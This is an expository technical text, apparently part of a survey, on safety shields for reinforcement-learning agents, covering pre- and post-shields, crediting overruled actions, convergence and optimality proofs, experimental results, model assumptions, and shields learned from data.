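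Templates for safety games are maximally permissive, but those with live groups sometimes exclude winning strategies. Suppose an agent in position *a* must visit position *d* infinitely often. It can go there directly or move to *b*, where its opponent sends it either to *d* or back to *a*. The agent can win by trying *b* first and going directly to *d* only if it is sent back. But if the opponent always sends the agent on to *d*, the agent never uses the direct move. The template excludes this strategy because it requires the agent to use that move infinitely often. In return, the designers get a simple description that they can compute about as quickly as a single winning strategy and combine with templates for other requirements.

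In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) turn templates into "strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields" (STARs) for trained agents that choose at random. A STAR sets the probability of unsafe moves to zero and lowers the probability of a co-live move each time the agent uses it. For each live group, it counts how often the agent could have used one of the group's moves but didn't, and raises the probability of those moves by $\gamma$ times this count. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, removes any move whose probability is at most a small cutoff $\theta$, and rescales again.

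Suppose the drone's own policy hovers with probability 0.9 and lands with probability 0.1 in every step. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the probability of hovering again after $k$ steps of hovering is

$$\frac{0.9}{1 + 0.1k}$$

before the cutoff. This is 0.45 after ten steps and about 0.08 after a hundred. If $\theta = 0.05$, the shield removes hovering altogether after 170 steps, and the drone has to land. With $\gamma = 0.01$ this happens after 1,700 steps. The shield therefore does impose a deadline, but one that depends on the agent's policy and on $\gamma$, and that arrives gradually. A policy that hovers with probability 0.9 for the first 2,000 steps and then lands would meet the requirement without help, yet both settings would change it.

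Anand and colleagues prove that every run under the shield meets the requirement if it starts in the winning region. Designers can treat random outcomes as an opponent's moves or as random. In the second case, the guarantee holds with probability 1 and covers a drone whose landing attempts each succeed half the time. Either way, they need to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

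An approximate guarantee for runs of limited length replaces maximal permissiveness. For any length $\ell$ and any margin $\varepsilon$, designers can choose $\gamma$ and $\theta$ small enough that every history of length $\ell$ that could still lead to success keeps at least its original probability minus $\varepsilon$. The length must be chosen first, because once $\gamma$ and $\theta$ are fixed, a long enough history of hovering has probability zero, whatever its original probability.

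This is often enough to preserve the agent's reward. With a discount factor below 1, distant rewards count for little, so a shield that changes the early steps only slightly has little effect on the return. Anand and colleagues prove that designers can make the loss as small as they like, provided that every state is in the winning region. Since $\gamma$ can change while the agent is running, an operator could keep it low during normal work and raise it when a robot must reach a charging station before its battery runs out.

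## Placing the shield in the learning loop

Designers can place a shield in front of the agent or behind it. Both positions keep the agent safe, but they affect learning differently. A shield behind the agent, called a post-shield, sometimes executes an action the agent didn't choose, and the designers then have to decide what the agent should learn from the result.

### One step with a pre-shield

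Take the car from the earlier example, eight cells from the cliff at speed 3, and suppose it earns a reward of 1 for each cell it moves. With a pre-shield, one time step goes as follows:

1. The environment reports the distance and the speed to the shield and the agent.
2. The shield looks up the safe actions, which are braking and keeping the speed, and gives the agent this list.
3. The agent picks one of them, say keeping the speed.
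4. The environment carries out the action. The car is now five cells from the cliff at speed 3, and the agent receives a reward of 3.
5. The agent credits this reward to keeping the speed.

If a rule depends on the past, as the rule for the water tank's valve does, the shield also reads the chosen action and updates its record.

With a pre-shield, the environment always executes the action the agent chooses, so it is clear which action earned the reward. But the learning algorithm has to support action masking, which means accepting a list of permitted actions. The agent's neural network usually gives every action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The mask sets the probabilities of unsafe actions to 0 and rescales the others, as in the formula for $T(\pi)$ given earlier. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have masked versions, including proximal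 policy optimization (PPO) and deep Q-learning, and that a pre-shield can be hard to add to an algorithm without one.

Q-learning needs the mask in two places. The algorithm keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives the reward $r$, it shifts this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{b \in A_W(s')} Q(s',b),$$

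where $A_W(s')$ is again the set of safe actions in $s'$. The mask has to limit both the agent's choice of action and this maximum.

Suppose the agent heating the water tank receives a reward of $-1$ every second, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and all estimates start at 0. Every policy then has a return of $-1/(1-0.99) = -100$. At 95 litres with the valve closed, the shield never lets the agent open the valve, so the estimate for opening it stays at 0. If the maximum included this estimate, the value of that state would appear to be 0 instead of $-100$, and the agent would learn to fill the tank to 95 litres.

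### One step with a post-shield

With a post-shield, the agent chooses first and may pick any action. Suppose the car is in the same state as before and the agent chooses to accelerate. The shield looks up this action, finds that it is unsafe, and replaces it with keeping the same speed. The environment executes the replacement, and the agent receives the reward of 3 and is told which action was executed. If the agent had chosen to brake, the shield would have passed the choice on unchanged.

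A post-shield works with any learning algorithm. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it even works with a policy that no longer learns, and that the agent doesn't need to know about the shield.

Designers must choose how to pick substitute actions. Pranger and Könighofer suggest a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest estimated return. The choice affects what the agent explores. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a fixed substitute gets tried more often than the other safe actions, while a random substitute spreads the extra exploration evenly among them.

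Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent influence the substitution by submitting a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe action on the list, and selects a safe action itself only if the list contains none. Suppose the car is six cells from the cliff at speed 3, where only braking is safe, and the agent submits "accelerate, keep speed". The shield rejects both and brakes. The agent can update three estimates after this single step, one for each rejected action and one for braking.

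### Crediting an overruled action

When the shield replaces accelerating with keeping the speed, the reward of 3 belongs to keeping the speed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that an agent's critic, the part that estimates returns, should learn from the executed action and not only from the proposed one. It is less obvious what the agent should record for accelerating, which never happened. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options, a penalty and the reward of the substitute. Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways of recording such a step. With a penalty of 10, they work out as follows:

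| Method | Recorded for accelerating | Recorded for keeping the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute's reward | 3 | Nothing |
| Penalty | 3 − 10 = −7 | Nothing |
| Executed action only | Nothing | 3 |
| Penalty and executed action | −7 | 3 |

If the agent credits the substitute action's reward to accelerating, the two actions look equally good, and it does not learn to stop proposing the unsafe one. If it records only the executed action, the estimate for accelerating keeps its initial value, which can mislead the agent in the same way as the missing mask in the water tank. Recording the executed action can also cause problems for algorithms such as PPO, which assume the agent's current policy chose all the recorded actions.

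A penalty for overruled proposals gives the agent a reason to avoid proposing unsafe actions. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) warn in *Safety through Permissibility* that adding safety penalties to the reward generally changes which policy is optimal. This penalty is an exception. Suppose the shield always replaces the unsafe action $a$ with the safe action $b$, and the penalty is $c$. Proposing $a$ is then worth $c$ less than proposing $b$, because everything else that follows is the same. The best policy under the penalty therefore never proposes an unsafe action, and it receives as much reward as the best policy without the penalty.

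The experimental evidence on penalties is mixed. Krasowski and colleagues trained agents to stabilise a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Penalised agents earned the highest rewards and needed the fewest corrections, and on average they earned more than the unshielded agents. But in one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, penalised agents settled on a longer path than necessary. The penalty leaves the optimum unchanged, so these agents had probably not explored enough by the end of training.

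When actions are continuous, a shield can replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe value. If the highest safe speed is 5, the shield changes proposals of 6 and 60 to 5, and both earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward that 6 was nearly safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this "action aliasing". A common remedy is to penalize larger corrections more. Substituting the nearest safe value can also disrupt the learning algorithm, but Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, found simple corrections for both Q-learning and algorithms that adjust the policy directly.

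### Why the shield has to stay on

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a post-shield must stay active after training under either of their reward rules. If overruled actions receive the substitute's reward, the final policy may well propose unsafe actions. In the car example, accelerating and keeping the speed have the same estimated value, so the agent might choose either. If it chose to accelerate without the shield, the car would pass the last point where it could stop.

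With a penalty, the ideal final policy is safe, but real training ends before the agent has learned it. The agent may have visited some states only a few times, or never. A neural network also generalises from one state to another, and can overestimate the value of an unsafe action in a state where the agent has never tried it. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* notes that agents that keep exploring after training may still violate safety.

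A pre-shield is no easier to remove. In the water tank, the estimate for opening the valve at 95 litres is still 0 at the end of training, while the estimates for the actions the agent has tried are all close to −100. Without the mask, the agent would pick the forbidden action because it has the highest estimate.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) instead holds that the shield may be discarded once the agent has learned an optimal policy. This is reasonable if the designers can list the agent's final choice for every state, because the mask has already been applied to those choices. They can also discard the shield if they have proved that the final policy is safe on its own, since a maximally permissive shield would never change it. But they gain little by removing it in that case, because a table lookup is fast.

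Adding the shield only after training is also a mistake. Suppose an agent has learned without a shield to take the short route past the lava. At the first slippery tile, the shield blocks the step and makes the agent wait. The agent is still in the same state, so it proposes the same step, and the shield blocks it again. The agent stays out of the lava but never reaches the goal, and earns 0 instead of the 0.78 it would earn by taking the detour. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this risk for robots, which may get stuck and never complete their task.

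Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, observed a milder version of this problem on a small real drone. They used a safety filter, the usual name for a shield in control engineering. A controller trained without the filter followed its reference path poorly once they switched the filter on. One trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections flew the drone more smoothly and stayed closer to the path.

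### Why learning still converges

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy in any MDP that meets certain conditions. These proofs still apply with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP.

For a pre-shield, the new MDP is the original one without the unsafe actions. For a post-shield, let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the shield executes when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$. The new MDP has the transition probabilities and rewards

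$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a)).$$

In the car example, this means that the action "accelerate" sometimes leaves the speed unchanged. The agent never knew in advance what its actions would do, so it can learn this the same way it learns everything else about the environment.

The first of the argument's several conditions is that the shield must not change during training. If it picks substitutes at random, it has to use the same probabilities every time. A shield that relaxes its risk threshold as the agent improves doesn't meet this condition, and neither does the one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which changes as new data arrive. A shield that substitutes the safe action with the highest current value estimate can meet it, even though the estimates keep changing, because this rule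 is equivalent to having the agent submit a full ranking of its actions. If we treat the ranking as the agent's decision, the same decision in the same state always leads to the same executed action.

The agent must also observe everything the shield's response depends on. In the water tank, the shield's response to a proposal to close the valve depends on how long the valve has been open. If the agent observes only the level and the valve position, the same proposal can have different results in what looks like the same state, and the environment is no longer an MDP from the agent's point of view. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore give the agent access to the shield's state. This is unnecessary if the rules concern only single moments, such as "never touch a wall", and the current observation determines the state of the abstraction.

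*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds that the rewards must be bounded and follow rules that don't change over time. The algorithm's own conditions still apply. Q-learning, for instance, has to try every available action in every state repeatedly. A shield doesn't give a convergence guarantee to an algorithm that lacks one.

### Why the best safe policy stays within reach

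As explained earlier, the best return under a maximally permissive shield equals the best return of any safe policy. Oh and colleagues show that this also holds for an agent that proposes unsafe actions and leaves the shield to correct them. Their proof uses the equation for optimal returns. Let $V(s)$ be the highest return the agent can expect from state $s$ with the shield on. It satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A}\Big[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\phi(s,a))\,V(s')\Big].$$

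As $a$ ranges over all the agent's proposals, the executed action $\phi(s,a)$ ranges over exactly the safe actions. It is never unsafe, because the shield replaces every unsafe proposal. It can also be any safe action $b$, because the agent only has to propose $b$ and a maximally permissive shield will let it through. The equation is therefore the same as

$$V(s) = \max_{b \in A_W(s)}\Big[r(s,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b)\,V(s')\Big],$$

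which describes the best return of any safe policy. For a discount factor below 1 the equation has only one solution, so the two returns are equal.

Oh and colleagues also cover training that stops early. If the learned policy's return under the shield is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under that shield, the policy and shield together achieve a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return. This holds only if the designers keep using the same shield, because the learned policy may rely on its corrections.

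If the shield also blocked some safe actions, the maximum would cover fewer actions and could be lower. For example, a stricter shield that kept the agent far from the lava might lengthen the safe detour from 25 steps to 40. The best possible return would then fall from about 0.78 to $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$, and more training could not raise it.

The theorem describes only the end result of learning, and gives no information about how long learning takes. For that, we need experiments.

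### Where shields have sped up learning

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four tasks. In the first, a robot used a table of Q-values to learn to visit coloured regions of a grid in a fixed order. They ran this task on two grids. The 9×9 grid had walls and four bombs, and the robot was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In the 15×9 grid, the robot had to avoid the walls and another agent that circled the centre. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the 9×9 grid, which had the extra rule about bombs, and 0.6 seconds for the 15×9 grid.

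Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the smaller grid, a shielded robot that ranked three actions and an unshielded robot with ordinary penalties both reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions did not. In the larger grid, only a robot that ranked three actions and received no penalties for overruled proposals found the optimal path. A shielded robot that proposed one action at a time settled on a longer path.

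In the second task, a car had to drive clockwise around a block without hitting the walls. It moved 3 pixels per step in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, and a neural network chose its heading. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and computing the shield took 2 seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which improved throughout training but was still crashing at the end.

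The third task was the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine picks up divers and fights off enemies. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing without any divers while it still had enough oxygen. With the shield, the agent never broke these rules, but it learned no faster and scored no higher than without it, probably because the score depends mostly on fighting enemies and picking up divers, which the shield did not affect.

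The last task was the water tank, where the heating cost had several local minima. With both Q-learning and SARSA, a related algorithm, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but the shielded ones needed much less time.

The more recent experiments of Könighofer and colleagues used PPO, with results averaged over five runs. The first of their two drone demonstrations is the one mentioned earlier, in which a second drone shares the grid. The agent received a reward for reaching the target, a small penalty for each step and a larger one for a collision. The shielded agent used a masked version of PPO, and its shield was set to allow no risk. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward, but the shielded agent reached that level in a fraction of the time. The researchers attribute the faster learning to the shield, which handled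 the difficult part of the task, staying clear of the other drone.

Pranger and Könighofer obtained a larger difference in MiniGridSafe, their collection of small grid worlds, which includes the two described earlier. In the grid with a patrolling adversary, the agent lost 0.01 for each step, as well as the penalty for being caught. With a shield that tolerated no risk, it quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low throughout training. In the grid with lava, the agent slipped with probability 0.1 on the slippery tiles. The shields there tolerated risks of 0.01 and 0.001, so this experiment doesn't test a classical shield. Agents with these shields earned high rewards early on and fell into the lava only a few times.

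All these worlds are small, and in several the shield's model matched the environment exactly. Oh and colleagues ran a harder test on a simulated robot car with 40 or 72 sensor readings and continuous controls. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive as fast as possible along a circle inside a square wall. They compared two filters with an unfiltered agent and a standard method for constrained MDPs, using five runs each. The stronger filter simulated up to 100 steps ahead to check that the car could still stop, while the weaker one relied on a learned estimate of safety.

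The car never broke a rule under the stronger filter. The weaker filter made mistakes, but the car still had fewer accidents than without a filter. In the goal task, the filtered and unfiltered agents earned nearly the same reward. In the circle task, the agent with the stronger filter learned much faster and earned clearly more reward. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward for speed draws the car towards the wall, so the filter prevents many useless attempts. In the goal task, the direct route is often safe, so the filter has less to prevent.

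The filter must have raised the reward in the circle task by making a good policy easier to find. The optimality theorem can't explain the increase, because an unfiltered agent can do everything a filtered one can, so its best possible return is at least as high. One possible reason is that accidents ended the unfiltered agent's episodes early, which left it with less experience of successful driving. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* makes a similar point about tasks with rare rewards, where shields help by making episodes longer.

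Krasowski and colleagues found a smaller effect in experiments with the quadrotor and an inverted pendulum. Shielded agents did better than unshielded ones early in training and converged about as fast or faster. The unshielded agents kept violating the safety rules even after their rewards stopped improving.

### What it costs to tolerate no risk

The second drone demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues shows how a shield can lower the final reward. The drone had to deliver a package past some buildings, and in each cell the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course. The researchers compared an unshielded agent with three shields, which limited the risk of a crash within the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%.

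The agents learned three kinds of route:

| Shield | Route learned |
|---|---|
| None | The shortest path, through a narrow gap and close to the buildings |
| 3% or 5% risk | Between the buildings, but slightly further away from them |
| No risk | A long way around the buildings |

The agents that could take a small risk learned fastest and earned the most. The agent that could take no risk earned less in the end, because its shield ruled out the shorter routes and it had to fly further. More training would not have helped. Crashes during training fell as the shields became stricter.

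This result is consistent with the optimality theorem, because every policy with no risk in this grid takes a detour. Whether the detour is worth it depends on how bad a crash would be, which the experiment's reward function may not reflect accurately. A designer who considers a crash unacceptable would choose the longest route even though it has the lowest reward.

The unshielded agent also earned less than the agents with a 3% or 5% limit, although it could fly the same routes. It settled on a risky path and did not find the better one nearby. In this grid, a moderate limit on risk improved the final policy, but a complete ban made it worse.

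### Agents that have never had an accident

One drawback of shields, according to Könighofer and colleagues, is that they prevent the agent from learning about danger. Visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise and learn its task, and a restrictive shield may keep it from exploring enough to find the best policy. Krasowski and colleagues likewise suggest that unshielded agents may sometimes learn more about how the environment behaves because they try unsafe actions.

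While the shield is on, this ignorance does little harm, because the agent never leaves the winning region and the theorem guarantees that the best safe policy doesn't need to either. The alternative is to learn from accidents, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not with a real drone. The experiments above are also evidence against the strongest form of the objection. Shielded agents usually learned at least as fast as unshielded ones, so experience of accidents can't have been essential for learning those tasks.

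The objection is more serious if the shield fails or someone switches it off. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform poorly without it. In the water tank, the shielded agent ranked the forbidden action above all the others. An unshielded agent that had let the tank overflow many times would at least have learned to avoid doing so. The experiments on learning speed don't help us judge this risk, because the researchers were mostly interested in how shielded agents perform with their shields on.

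Penalizing the agent when the shield overrules its actions is a partial remedy. The agent learns which actions the shield blocks without carrying them out, and it relies on the shield less often. But it still doesn't learn what to do in the states the shield keeps it out of. If wind pushes a drone into a state that the model had ruled out, the drone has no experience of recovering from there.

Designers with a good simulator could let the agent have accidents there first, then continue training with the shield on so that it also learns to work with the shield's corrections. This would give the agent some experience of danger without real harm. However, it would lose some of the training time that shields save, and the agent would learn only about the kinds of accident the simulator can reproduce.

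## What the guarantee assumes about the model

The safety proof shows that a shielded agent never reaches a bad state of the model. Könighofer and colleagues therefore call a shield's guarantees "always relative to the world model". Whether a real shielded drone never hits a building depends on how well the model covers the real environment.

### Including everything that can happen

Let $\alpha(s)$ be the model state that represents the real state $s$. Several real states may share one model state. The guarantee carries over to the real environment if two conditions hold:

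1. Whenever action $a$ can lead from $s$ to $s'$ in reality, the model includes that step, so that $\alpha(s') \in \mathrm{Post}(\alpha(s),a)$.
2. Whenever a real state $s$ is bad, $\alpha(s)$ is a bad state of the model.

This holds because, for any real run $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ under the shield that starts in the winning region, $\alpha(s_0), \alpha(s_1), \alpha(s_2), \dots$ is a run of the model by the first condition. The shield keeps all such runs out of bad states, so by the second condition, none of the real states is bad.

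Alshiekh and colleagues state the first condition in terms of whole runs. Their abstraction is an automaton that reads each observation and action and enters an error state when it reads something the designers consider impossible. The abstraction is valid if no run of the real environment leads to that state.

The model may also permit things that never happen. The example of the car and the cliff shows how a model that permits too much differs from one that permits too little. On a dry road, a car at speed 3 can stop if the cliff is at least 4 cells away. If the brakes may fail, but never twice in a row, the car needs at least 10 cells.

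| Brakes in the model | Real brakes | Distance the shield requires at speed 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work | Always work | 4 cells | Safe |
| Always work | May fail once | 4 cells | The car may go over the cliff |
| May fail once | Always work | 10 cells | Safe, but stricter than necessary |
| May fail once | May fail once | 10 cells | Safe |

In the second row, a car four cells from the cliff tries to brake and fails, which leaves it one cell away at speed 3. Even if the brakes work in the next step, the car moves two cells and goes over the edge.

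Adding a behaviour to the model gives the opponent another move, so the winning region can only shrink or stay the same. If designers leave out a behaviour that the real environment has, the winning region may include states from which that environment can force an accident. A maximally permissive shield leaves no margin for such omissions, because it lets the agent go right up to the edge of the winning region. Designers who doubt their model can add a margin, but the shield will then block some policies that are safe.

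Some superfluous behaviour in the model is hard to avoid. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) divide a robot's positions and headings into grid cells. Their model has to permit every outcome possible from anywhere in a cell, even if the robot's exact position rules some of them out. They note that their shields are maximally permissive only with respect to this grid model. A finer grid reduces the loss of permissiveness but takes longer to process. The computation before deployment took about 3 minutes with the coarsest grid and 19 minutes with the finest.

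### When the environment leaves the model

In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, the opponent may choose any observation, including one that the abstraction rules out. If the agent lost whenever that happened, the opponent could win from every state by choosing an impossible observation, and no shield would exist. This is why such cases count as wins for the agent, as in the water tank's game. Let $Q$ be the states of the automaton for the safety rules and $Q_M$ those of the abstraction, and let $F$ and $F_M$ be the same sets without the error states. The agent has to stay in

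$$(F \times Q_M) \;\cup\; (Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)).$$

The first part contains the states in which no rule has been broken. The second contains all states in which the environment has left the abstraction, whether or not a rule has been broken. Alshiekh and colleagues merge the second part into a single "paradise state".

The correctness proof shows that a shielded agent can break a rule only if the environment has behaved in a way the abstraction does not allow. After that, the guarantee no longer applies, because every action in the resulting paradise state counts as winning and the shield allows all of them.

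Suppose the car's model rules out two brake failures in a row, but the brakes do fail twice in a row when the car is a hundred cells from the cliff and moving at speed 1. The car is not in danger yet. However, a shield that follows the construction literally would now let the agent drive over the edge.

A practical system should treat the paradise state as an alarm and switch to a fallback such as braking. It could also restart the shield from the model state that matches the car's current position and speed, if that state is in the winning region. The guarantee would then hold as long as the environment followed the model, but the double failure is a reason to doubt that it will.

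In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) respond to such a failure by changing the model. They write specifications in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic that separates assumptions about the environment from requirements on the agent. In one of their examples, an agent controls a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If both occur at once, no pump setting satisfies both requirements.

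In their system, a checker compares each step with the assumptions. When it finds a violation, it pauses the agent, and a learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. If a shield still exists for the original requirements, the system computes it and continues. Otherwise, the program weakens the requirements too. It has to weaken them in the mine because the two requirements contradict each other once the assumption is gone.

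The repaired shield may therefore guarantee less than the original, and the repair begins only after the assumption has failed. A repair can also weaken the guarantee more than necessary. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) describes an arbiter that controls access to a shared bus, the line over which several devices communicate. When the bus unexpectedly becomes inactive, an existing repair method drops both the assumption about the bus and one of the requirements. A weaker assumption, that the bus is active whenever the arbiter grants access to it, would have preserved all the requirements.

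### Errors that no shield can detect

A checker can notice when the environment does something the model rules out, but errors in the labels are harder to notice. Suppose a crane now stands in a cell that the drone's map marks as free. The shield lets the drone fly there, because in the model the drone is only moving to another free cell. The second condition has failed, since a bad real state has a harmless label, yet the model permits every observation up to the crash. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield does not protect against reaching a state that the model wrongly marks as unproblematic.

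Perception errors have a similar effect. If a car's vision system classifies a pedestrian as a shadow, the shield looks up the safe actions for an empty road. Those actions may be unsafe with a pedestrian there, even if the shield's table is correct.

Designers can include sensor errors in the model by letting the opponent decide when a sensor fails. But if the opponent can hide a pedestrian at any time, hardly any way of driving remains safe. Könighofer and colleagues consider it too pessimistic to assume that sensors always fail and too optimistic to ignore failures. They suggest giving failures a probability, which replaces the absolute guarantee with a limit on risk.

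The specification can also be incomplete. Neither of the two rules in the *Seaquest* experiment covered enemies, so the agent could obey both, as the shield guaranteed, and still lose the submarine in combat. The safety proof cannot show that the list of rules is complete, so designers have to look for missing rules in other ways, such as tests and accident reports.

### Learning a model during training

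So far, the designers have known enough about the environment to model it. If they know nothing about it, no shield can guarantee safety from the first step. For example, an agent might have to press one of two buttons. In one possible environment the left button causes an explosion, and in another the right one does. Each environment has a safe policy, but no policy is safe in both, and the agent has no data to distinguish them before it presses a button.

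Alshiekh and colleagues say that some prior model is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment. Methods that learn the model can still reduce the number of accidents.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that learns an automaton while the agent trains. The system records the agent's actions, the environment's observable moves and the results, and arranges them in a tree where sequences with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges points in the tree whose recorded continuations agree, to produce a smaller automaton with loops. It computes a shield from this automaton and the safety rules by solving a safety game, and repeats the process regularly as new data arrive.

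Merging lets the shield block some accidents before they first happen. If the system has merged two positions and the agent then crashes by moving east from one, the shield blocks that move in both. Merging too eagerly can block harmless actions, particularly early in training, when there are few records to reveal a difference. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if they share a sufficiently long recorded continuation.

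The usual construction would block any action the agent has never tried, because the automaton has no transition for it that leads to a safe state, and the agent could then never explore. Waga and colleagues therefore send all untried transitions to an extra state that counts as safe. This reverses the approach of Alshiekh and colleagues, whose abstraction allows for any behaviour the designers have not ruled out. In the learned automaton, an outcome counts as dangerous only on the basis of the records or a merge. Early in training the automaton usually lacks many real behaviours, so the first condition for a sound model fails.

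When the shield relies on a learned automaton, the guarantee holds only in the limit. Waga and colleagues prove that the agent is safe once the automaton covers the real system. They argue that this eventually happens if the agent keeps exploring all the actions the shield allows and episodes are long enough to reach every state. They give no bound on the number of accidents before then. They also assume that the agent's action and the environment's observable move together determine the result of each step.

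In tests on seven tasks, with thirty training runs for each, the method led to fewer training episodes with undesired behaviour than either training without a shield or an earlier method for unknown environments. In a car-racing task, the number fell by about 77% compared with unshielded training. In a grid world with a second robot, it fell only from about 7,000 to 5,600. The final controllers there also did worse, avoiding undesired behaviour in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without a shield, probably because the shield had blocked some useful exploration.

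This kind of shield starts out permissive and tends to become stricter as the agent has more accidents. So does the shield in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022), which at first allows every action. The method learns an MDP instead of a deterministic automaton, so it can handle random outcomes, such as slipping. It merges two points in the tree if statistical tests find no significant difference between their continuations, and it uses observed frequencies as transition probabilities. The shield then blocks actions that make an accident within a set number of steps too likely compared with the safest action. In slippery grid worlds, later shields prevented many violations. But an observed frequency may be far from the true probability, so limiting the estimated risk does not guarantee a limit on the real risk.

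### Learning sets of probabilities

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) deal with this uncertainty by sampling every action in every state many times and computing a confidence interval for each transition probability, instead of a single number. The result is a robust MDP, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from within the intervals at each step.

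This adversary is weaker than the opponent in a safety game, who can choose any possible outcome. If the probability that a gust pushes the drone off course on a given move lies in the interval from 3% to 7%, the adversary can choose 7% but cannot make it certain. As the intervals narrow, the robust MDP approaches the real one.

The shield uses the risk budgets described earlier, but requires the expected remaining budget after each action to stay within the current budget even for the worst probabilities in the intervals. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie in the intervals, every policy that follows the shield breaks the rules with probability at most a threshold $p$.

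In the experiments, the intervals were wide enough to contain all the true probabilities with 95% confidence. The guarantee therefore allows for failure from bad luck during a run, which the threshold $p$ covers, and from bad luck in the designers' data collection, which accounts for the other 5%. If the data were misleading, the shield may be unsafe, and it will remain so on every run until someone replaces it.

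More data makes this shield more permissive, which is the opposite of what happens in dynamic shielding. With few samples, the intervals are so wide that even the most careful policy may exceed the threshold in the worst case, and then no shield exists. More samples make the worst case less severe, so the shield allows more policies. Under further conditions, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound the difference between the best return under the shield and the best safe return in the real MDP. Their bound falls as the learned probabilities approach the true ones.

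The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples were not enough to build a robust shield. The robust shields that did exist met the required safety level, and with more samples their rewards rose close to those of a shield based on the true probabilities.

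Shields based on single estimates often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently failed to meet the safety level. Small samples can make a risky action look safe. An action with a 5% risk causes no accident in ten trials about 60% of the time, and its estimated risk is then zero. The researchers measured safety on only 15 episodes and averaged over three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence for the robust shields than the experiments are.

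The samples came from a simulator, which matters because the method has to try dangerous actions as well as safe ones. The designers then have to trust that the simulator has the same transition probabilities as the real environment.

A safety proof may also fail to cover a shield that designers keep updating. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) use data to estimate the states in which an agent can stay safe for a fixed number of steps with high probability. Their proof applies to a set of states chosen before looking at the data, and it requires a separate, independent set of data for each step of the backward calculation. If a system uses the same data to search for a safe set and to check it, the proof needs an additional argument. They therefore present their repeatedly updated shield as a practical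 method motivated by the theory and don't claim that the proof covers it.

### Why data cannot show that something is impossible

Whether a state lies in the classical winning region depends only on which transitions are possible, and samples cannot determine which ones are. If a transition has probability $q$, then $N$ independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-q)^N$, which is positive for every $q$ below 1. A gust that occurs once in a million moves is absent from about 98% of data sets with 20,000 samples.

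The confidence intervals of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues reflect this. If a transition never occurs in $N$ samples, its interval runs from 0 to

$$1 - \left(\frac{\tau}{2}\right)^{1/N},$$

where $\tau$ is the permitted chance that this one interval is wrong. For an overall confidence of 95%, the intervals for all transitions have to share the remaining 5%. With 1,000 transitions, each gets only $\tau = 0.00005$. The upper limits are then as follows:

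| Samples without the transition | Upper limit if it is the only transition | Upper limit if it is one of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 65% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 1.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.018% | 0.053% |

The limit falls but never reaches zero, so data alone are almost useless for a classical shield. They cannot rule out a tiny probability that any action in any state leads straight to a bad state, so the winning region is empty.

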